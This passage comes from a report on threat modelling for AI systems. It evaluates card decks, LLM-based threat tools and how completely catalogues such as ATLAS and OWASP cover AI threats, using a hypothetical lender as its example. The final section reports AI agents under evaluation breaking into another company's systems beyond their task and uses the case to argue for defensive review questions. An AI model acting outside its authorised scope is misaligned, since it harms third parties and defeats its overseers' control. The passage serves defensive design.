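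This is good evidence that written prompts help even people who know the field. However, Li and colleagues developed the list, built the scenarios around it and used it to draw up the reference answers. The deck in the lender's review might not fit the system as well. The groups were also small, averaging six or seven people, because the 26 participants were split across two products and two conditions.

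In an earlier pilot with 14 privacy students, those who used the unawareness category from LINDDUN PRO did worse than those who had no framework. The groups were tiny, but the result is plausible, because people who follow a list that fits the task badly have less time to use their own judgement. A team examining one narrow part of its system may do better with ten well-chosen PLOT4AI cards than with a whole category.

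There is less evidence for Barberá's own approach. Wuyts and Barberá list effective elicitation and less rework among the benefits of their machine learning project, but they give no counts. None of the studies in this section measures the recall or precision of a team using PLOT4AI.

### Discussing machine learning with Value Cards

Cards might also help people understand the choices behind a model, a benefit that is hard to measure by counting threats. *Value Cards* (2020) tested this in a computer science course at Carnegie Mellon. The data covers 56 students in 14 groups, who discussed a model that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.

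Every group received model cards describing eight versions of the model with different error rates. Some groups also had persona cards, which gave them the viewpoint of a judge, a defendant, a community member or a fairness campaigner. Others had checklist cards about who might be affected and how, and some had both. Three groups had only the model cards. Each group had to recommend a version or explain why it could not agree on one.

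Students' average score on a quiz about measures of model performance rose from 0.68 before the discussion to 0.84 a week later. The average number of measures they considered important also rose, from 2.3 to 2.8. The second quiz was about loan applications, so students could apply what they had learned to a different problem.

The rise in the quiz score is for all the groups combined, and every group had some kind of card. The cards may have caused the rise, but so may an hour of discussion, a second attempt at a quiz or another week of the course. One student in a group with only model cards said that everything made much more sense after the discussion.

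For the lender, the study supports explaining the model's errors before asking whether the model is fair. A loan officer who understands that a false alarm means refusing a reliable borrower can contribute more to the bias cards, but the study does not show that the group would then find more threats. The persona cards also cannot replace the debt adviser, because each card gives a whole group of people one main concern. The toolkit's designers told students to treat these viewpoints only as a starting point.

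### Rebuilding an expert's threat model

ThreatFinderAI, a software tool from the University of Zurich, allows a more direct comparison with experts on an AI system. The user draws the system with symbols for parts such as training data and models. The tool suggests threats by looking up these parts in material from ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user decides which threats to keep.

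von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, first had four experts analyse a platform for training models on medical data. Two were specialists in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They identified 44 threats. Seven other people then analysed the same platform with the tool after watching a video tutorial. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, and they included a pharmacist and a lawyer.

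The experts judged that four of the seven participants had found all the relevant threats. These were the two data scientists, a software graduate and, surprisingly, the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the parts of the system. The paper's summary overstates the individual results by saying that participants identified all potential threats.

This looks much better than the STRIDE students' 36 percent recall, but the tasks were different. The tool's library contained 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have perfect recall. If only the experts' 44 threats were valid, that person's precision would be 46 percent. The paper names the participants who found everything relevant but does not give the number of irrelevant threats each one kept. It says users still have to discard some.

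The same people also wrote the reference model and judged the results, and a different panel might have considered other threats relevant. Even so, the test suggests that people without security training can recognise an AI threat when they are shown it. Question cards rely on the same ability, but the lender's team can lose a threat while sorting the deck, before anyone has a chance to recognise it.

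### Language models as reviewers

A language model can answer every card in minutes, without a meeting. *PILLAR* (Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that does this with LINDDUN GO. The user supplies a written description of the system, a data flow diagram or both, and chooses how many cards to draw. The model receives one card at a time with the system description, and outputs whether the threat is present and why.

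PILLAR can also simulate a team by instructing several copies of a model, or models from different companies, to answer from different professional viewpoints. After the first round, each model receives all the answers and responds again. After the last round, another model reads the final opinions and gives a verdict on the card.

The main models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The paper claims that the simulated discussion makes the answers more accurate, but it has no test results to support this, although its introduction promises an evaluation. Telling one copy of a model to answer as a lawyer and another as a developer does not give either of them new facts. For example, neither can take into account how the lender's officers treated certain districts ten years ago unless somebody has put that in the description.

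Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared tools of this general kind with people. They used two applications that identify users by biometric features, such as a face, and set four baselines to represent the results of novice and expert threat modellers. Six tools produced 56 threat models, and other software measured how similar their wording was to that of the baselines.

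The threats the tools found somewhat resembled those people found, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had identified. The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability. Automatic matching made the large comparison possible, but it may have affected the scores, since two descriptions can use similar words for different attacks or different words for the same one.

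Other results depend heavily on the setup. *ThreatForest* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models' performance at finding threats in cloud systems varied substantially with the instructions. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports precision below 60 percent and recall below 30 percent for three existing tools on banking systems. Its own version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, scored above 70 percent on both. But much of that test measured whether the tools named the right codes from a NIST list of security controls. One of the three tools could not produce these codes at all, which is not the same as missing a threat.

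Precision and recall give a vague finding the same credit as one an engineer can act on, as long as both match the reference list. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues argue in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a good description points to the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. They show how models repeat common security advice instead. In one example, a tool listed the logging of login attempts, a security measure, as a threat.

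All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have come out since, so the low scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find. Better reasoning should help with attacks that combine several weaknesses, such as the broker's use of a public form and monthly retraining. It helps less when the documents leave out relevant facts, and a stronger model can still produce a convincing explanation for a threat that doesn't apply.

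The lender could sensibly give a current model the 98 PLOT4AI cards that the team discarded. The model would answer each card from the diagram and the design documents, and quote the passage that supports its answer. The team could then spend its half hour on the cards where the model's answers conflict with the decision to discard them, plus a few random cards in case the model and the team made the same mistake. If the model finds nothing, that would not prove the discarded cards were irrelevant.

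## How completely the libraries cover AI threats

A team or language model that goes through a deck card by card considers only the threats that have cards. Nobody knows what share of AI threats PLOT4AI's cards cover, and no researcher appears to have published an independent measurement, even in a student thesis.

Several papers mention the deck, but none of their comments is based on comparing its cards with a set of known threats. Liao and colleagues call it the only threat modelling resource that explicitly addresses both privacy and AI. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026), a paper on choosing measures against privacy threats in generative AI, briefly describes it as a practical library of threat cards. Savaliya and colleagues criticise how it elicits threats, but criticism of its structure has little bearing on its coverage, since a badly organised deck can still have a card for every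 threat. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for the deck, so it has no record of threats that a team using it later found it had missed.

Barberá invites users to report missing threats. These reports could build a record of gaps in the library, but people can only report threats they already know about. For now, the best evidence on coverage comes from tests of other methods and catalogues.

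### Three methods tested on one system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three methods on a real product and counted the kinds of threat that each one raised. They found the methods through a quick literature review. A search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, and eight of these described suitable methods. The researchers considered only methods that start from a system's architecture and had appeared at established software engineering or security venues. PLOT4AI would have failed on both counts. None of the three methods they chose is a card deck:

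- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE-type threats and countermeasures for four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process.
- ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) has predefined attacks for each of the three targets in its name.
- ThreatFinderAI is the Zurich tool that suggests threats for each part a user draws.

The product, which belongs to a small company, reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its data flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. Some of the processes use language models from Microsoft's Azure service, and the researchers analysed only those processes and the data going in and out of them.

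Nine of the ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications applied to this system. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses did not. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine (33 percent), while ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered four each (44 percent). All three methods raised sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also raised prompt injection.

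None of the three methods covered supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage or misinformation. Using all three would therefore have covered no more of the list than using ADMIn alone.

The supply chain result is surprising, because ATLAS, one of ThreatFinderAI's sources, does include techniques for compromising a supply chain. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that none of the methods has explicit elements for parts such as third-party machine learning libraries. That probably explains the gap in ThreatFinderAI, since nothing prompts the tool to suggest threats to a part the user cannot draw. The company especially needs to consider supply chain threats because it builds none of its own models. A card about suppliers would at least come up regardless of what the diagram showed.

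Support was also weak for threats that depend on how people use the output. A false figure in a market report does damage only if an employee or customer believes it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to trace where wrong output can go, who has to check it, and where people may rely on it too much.

The first 27 PLOT4AI cards cover seven of the same nine OWASP entries if indirect prompts count, and two if they don't, based on the earlier matches for the kitchen company's chatbot. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left out doubtful matches, so their 44 percent is not comparable with the seven. These results don't show that cards cover more than these methods, because how strictly someone matches the entries can affect the score more than the choice of method does.

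The researchers also applied the methods to one system themselves. A threat could be missing from the results because the method does not include it or because the researchers did not notice that it applied. The figures therefore reflect both what the libraries cover and how many of the applicable threats the researchers noticed.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, including how well it identified AI threats and how little effort it would take. However, they had only read about the methods, in a report that included the coverage results. They scored every method lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology.

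The team also rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and threats they would otherwise have missed, although ADMIn covered one more OWASP entry. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn was rated lower because many of its attacks target models, and the company gets its models from a supplier. A coverage score counts each entry equally, regardless of how much it matters to a particular system.

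One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt such a method, the team wanted checklists or other templates, a short training session, clear owners and a link to its ticketing system. Question cards are similar to the checklists, but the study does not show whether using them would have revealed the five missing kinds of threat.

### Bringing a privacy library up to date

Researchers can also estimate a library's gaps by trying to fill them, as Liao and colleagues did when they extended LINDDUN to generative AI. They started with a literature review (the paper gives the number of publications as both 58 and 65). In it, they distinguished four ways of using generative AI: querying a general model, querying a specialised one, using an application built around a model, and using an agent with outside tools. For each reported weakness, they recorded the scenario, the attacker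 and the LINDDUN threat type.

The researchers also analysed the human resources chatbot mentioned earlier, starting from its data flow diagram. This could reveal unpublished threats, while the literature could supply threats that the chatbot didn't have. Three threat modelling experts then discussed each new threat until they agreed on whether it was valid and where it belonged, and two industry experts reviewed the result. Along with the 100 new examples, the researchers changed three of LINDDUN's seven threat types.

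To validate the extended library, Liao and colleagues applied it to a more complex assistant made up of several agents. Three academic experts in threat modelling and two privacy experts from industry checked the analysis. Using a different system was a good choice because a library made from one chatbot will fit that chatbot. Liao and colleagues conclude that the library supports a comprehensive privacy analysis, but this kind of test is better at showing that the entries apply to another system than that none are missing. If a threat did not appear in the literature or the chatbot analysis, and the experts also overlooked it, the validation would probably not reveal it.

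The result suggests that older privacy cards are out of date mainly in their details, because four of the seven types needed no change. A team with an old LINDDUN GO deck will still consider whether its system discloses personal data, but it is much less likely to find an example of a language model repeating a customer's address memorised during training.

Savaliya and colleagues see a bigger gap, arguing that LINDDUN does not cover attacks on models, such as model inversion, which uses what a model produces or stores to reconstruct personal characteristics. But in a sample of their own tool's results, model inversion appears under LINDDUN's category "Disclosure of information". LINDDUN had a suitable category but no entry that described the attack. A specialist might think of model inversion after reading a card that mentions disclosure, but most developers who have never heard of the attack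 will not.

*Privy* (2025), which introduces a competing tool, criticises existing tools, including cards based on LINDDUN, for adapting slowly and rarely covering the full AI lifecycle, or AI at all. That is a fair criticism of a printed deck, but a team can partly fix it. Liao and colleagues publish their additions as supplementary material, so someone preparing a LINDDUN GO session could add a suitable example from them to each relevant card.

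### Two studies of gaps in the catalogues

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for threats missing from ATLAS. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 55 from research papers, and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

The paper describes the 26 as real-world incidents in ATLAS, which are different from its techniques. ATLAS may still cover some of the other 67 threats (72 percent), because an attack in a research paper can match an ATLAS technique even if ATLAS has no case study about it. Measuring coverage fairly would require comparing every threat with the full list of techniques and sub-techniques.

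ATLAS may already cover some of the threats that the paper lists as missing. The leakage of data that a model has memorised seems close to ATLAS's entry "LLM Data Leakage". MASTERKEY, an automated way of getting around a model's restrictions, may be a new way to carry out a known technique and not need its own entry. A better candidate for a new entry is an attack that uses the model's own preferences between different attempts to improve the next one. Whether a threat needs its own entry depends on how specific an ATLAS technique should be, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

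Foundjem and colleagues list 12 ATLAS tactics, but ATLAS already had 16 in November 2025, so at least part of their comparison seems to use an older version. They used a system based on GPT-4o to extract attack techniques and vulnerabilities from more than 300 articles. This made a large review possible, but the results need checking. For instance, the paper names GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, but GPT-2 is a transformer. Someone maintaining a deck can still use the paper's list of threats by searching the current ATLAS for each one and then deciding whether it deserves a card.

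Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, claims wider coverage than ATLAS, the OWASP list for language models, and the threat catalogue from the EU agency ENISA. His taxonomy has 53 entries in nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a model becoming less accurate as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. It does cover a wider range than ATLAS, and the lender's old prejudice would fit under biases.

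The evidence that the taxonomy is complete is much weaker. Huwyler classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database and fit them all into the taxonomy. Of these, 81 were misuse, 36 were unreliable outputs and seven were supply chain problems. Only nine fell into the other six domains, so the test shows very little about whether the entries on privacy or bias, for example, are complete.

Broad categories also make a perfect classification rate easy to achieve. Huwyler's misuse domain includes any unintended, unethical or malicious use of an AI system. A taxonomy with a single catch-all category would have classified all 133 cases too, but it would be useless in a design review.

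Huwyler had also used the database to decide which threats to prioritise, so it was not an independent test either. He is the paper's only author and does not mention anyone else classifying the incidents. He attributes the low counts for bias and drift to companies not disclosing such failures, which is plausible. The comparison with the other three catalogues is a short paragraph with no counts or table of matches. This evidence is much too weak to support his recommendation that auditors use the taxonomy as a "definitive" checklist for completeness.

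### Why one list is a poor test of another

Even a careful comparison inherits the gaps in its reference list. Suppose there are 100 threats to AI systems and a security catalogue lists 60 of them. Two decks compared with that catalogue might score as follows:

| | Security deck | Broad deck |
|---|---|---|
| Cards for the 60 threats in the catalogue | 45 | 36 |
| Cards for the other 40 threats | 10 | 36 |
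| Coverage measured against the catalogue | 75% | 60% |
| Real coverage | 55% | 72% |

The security deck looks better although it covers fewer threats. Nobody could draw up this table for real decks, because nobody has the complete list of 100 threats. Using the OWASP list to judge PLOT4AI runs into this difficulty, because the deck would score no higher for asking whether customers can seek redress than a deck that left the question out.

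Threat lists are also partly based on one another. For example, ThreatFinderAI and some PLOT4AI cards use ATLAS as a source. If a deck's author has read the reference list, agreement between the two partly reflects copying. Neither will include threats that nobody in the field has noticed.

Experts' reference lists have gaps too. Von der Assen and colleagues note that no "perfect" threat models exist to test a tool against. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) adds that experts may disagree or describe threats at different levels of detail.

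Comparing a deck with a list can still reveal particular gaps, even if the list is incomplete. If a deck has no card about excessive agency, which is on the OWASP list, the deck's author can add one. Researchers should therefore publish the names of the missing entries along with the percentage covered. They should also compare a deck with several lists that have different purposes and report each result separately, since an average would hide the fact that a deck covers security well but fairness badly.

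### Testing against incidents

Two public collections outside the threat libraries record AI incidents. The AI Incident Database includes actual harms and near misses, and AIAAIC covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Many of these cases involve no attacker. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a tool that compares a new product's description with those of past incidents and recommends relevant cases for the product's risk assessment.

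The lender could use such cases to test PLOT4AI. It would choose 20 incidents involving credit decisions, all from after May 2025, when version 2.0 came out. Older incidents are less suitable because Barberá may have used them to write the cards. Two people would work through the deck separately and decide whether any card would have raised the problem behind each incident. They should also record whether the card would have raised it directly or indirectly.

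If 15 of the 20 incidents had a card, the measured coverage would be 75 percent. With so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 89 percent, even if they were a random sample. The five incidents without a card would be more useful to the lender than the percentage, because the lender could write questions about them before its next review.

This test also has gaps. A case reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and makes it public. The lender's refusals might continue for years without meeting any of those conditions. A report may also describe the harm without explaining its cause, so the two people would have to guess which design decision the card should have covered. An incident database also cannot include a threat that has not happened yet.

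### Testing against known flaws

Adamov and colleagues took their reference set from two deliberately vulnerable applications, which people normally use to practise security testing. AzureGoat is a cloud application with seven known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank is an imitation bank with 63, including ten in its AI customer support. They gave each threat modelling tool an architecture diagram, a data flow diagram and a description, but not the list of vulnerabilities. An expert then checked, for each flaw, whether any of the resulting threats described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

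ThreMoLIA's developers compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE. ThreMoLIA gives the language model GPT-5 material from ATLAS, LINDDUN, the OWASP lists and other sources.

| Application and flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, 7 flaws | 4 (57%) | 7 (100%) |
| VulnBank, 63 flaws, first run | 35 (56%) | 46 (73%) |
| VulnBank, two later runs combined | Not applicable | 58 (92%) |

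ThreMoLIA had more documentation in its later runs on VulnBank. One of these runs covered 54 flaws, and the other, which had the most documentation, covered 52. Together they covered more flaws than either did alone.

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support. It covered 35 of the other 53 flaws, or 66 percent, so it was still useful for ordinary security. ThreMoLIA's best results included all ten AI flaws. This is clearer evidence of a gap than a comparison between two lists, because the flaws existed in the application. It supports using an AI-specific library alongside STRIDE when a system includes a language model.

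However, the test favours long lists of threats. Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, reasoning that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. So a tool could cover every flaw by producing more threats than anyone would read. The researchers also tested their own tool. Both public applications may have been in GPT-5's training data. They renamed the applications to make them harder to identify, but a model could still recognise a familiar design.

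People who build a deliberately flawed application will mostly choose flaws they know, perhaps from the same OWASP lists that a threat modelling tool uses. The flaws in AzureGoat and VulnBank are security flaws, and neither application was meant to test whether reviewers notice unfair decisions or the lack of a way to complain.

A suitable test of PLOT4AI would need a flawed organisation as well as flawed software. Researchers could invent a lender with biased records, an unchecked web form, a supplier whose data nobody has inspected, and loan officers who have 30 seconds to review each score. People who had never seen the deck should choose the flaws. The researchers could first measure coverage by checking which flaws have a card, then measure recall by giving the cards to several teams and counting the flaws they find.

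### Agents acting outside their authorised scope

Threat libraries also need updating as new kinds of failure appear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An up-to-date library should prompt anyone running agents to consider how the agents might act beyond their task, even if nobody has attacked them.

| Resource | Nearest entry | Would it prompt the question? |
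|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Rogue agents; also tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse | Yes |
| OWASP's language model list | Excessive Agency | Yes, at least about the agent's permissions |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques involving agents and their tools | Only if the team treats its own agent as the adversary |
| Huwyler's taxonomy | The misuse domain | Probably not |
| PLOT4AI, 2022 edition | Card 9, on human oversight of automatic decisions | Indirectly |
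| PLOT4AI 2.0 | Threats related to agentic AI | Possibly, depending on the wording of the cards |

Excessive Agency was already on OWASP's 2025 list, so a team could have considered this kind of threat without predicting the incident. But the entry helps only if a review includes it. It did not come up in any of Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' three methods, even though agents based on language models handled part of the company's e-mail and reporting.

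ATLAS would be more useful to the company under attack than to the people running the agents, who might not look for their own product in a catalogue of adversaries.

Huwyler's taxonomy has "Agentic AI" in its subtitle, but none of its 53 entries describes an agent exceeding its authority. Such an incident would still fit into the broad misuse domain, so it would count as a success for the taxonomy in a classification test. But a team reading the taxonomy beforehand would probably have no reason to think of that threat.

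Barberá included threats from agentic AI in PLOT4AI 2.0, but the library may not have a card about agents taking unauthorised actions. A team reviewing an agent should search the current file for one and write its own if it finds none. A suitable question for the card is "What could this agent reach if it ignored its instructions, and what would stop it?"

The team would have to list every account and system available to the lender's agent that collects missing documents. If the agent has a password for the credit bureau, an instruction to contact only applicants will not stop it from logging in there. The lender could remove the password, or give the agent an account that can only request the documents it needs.
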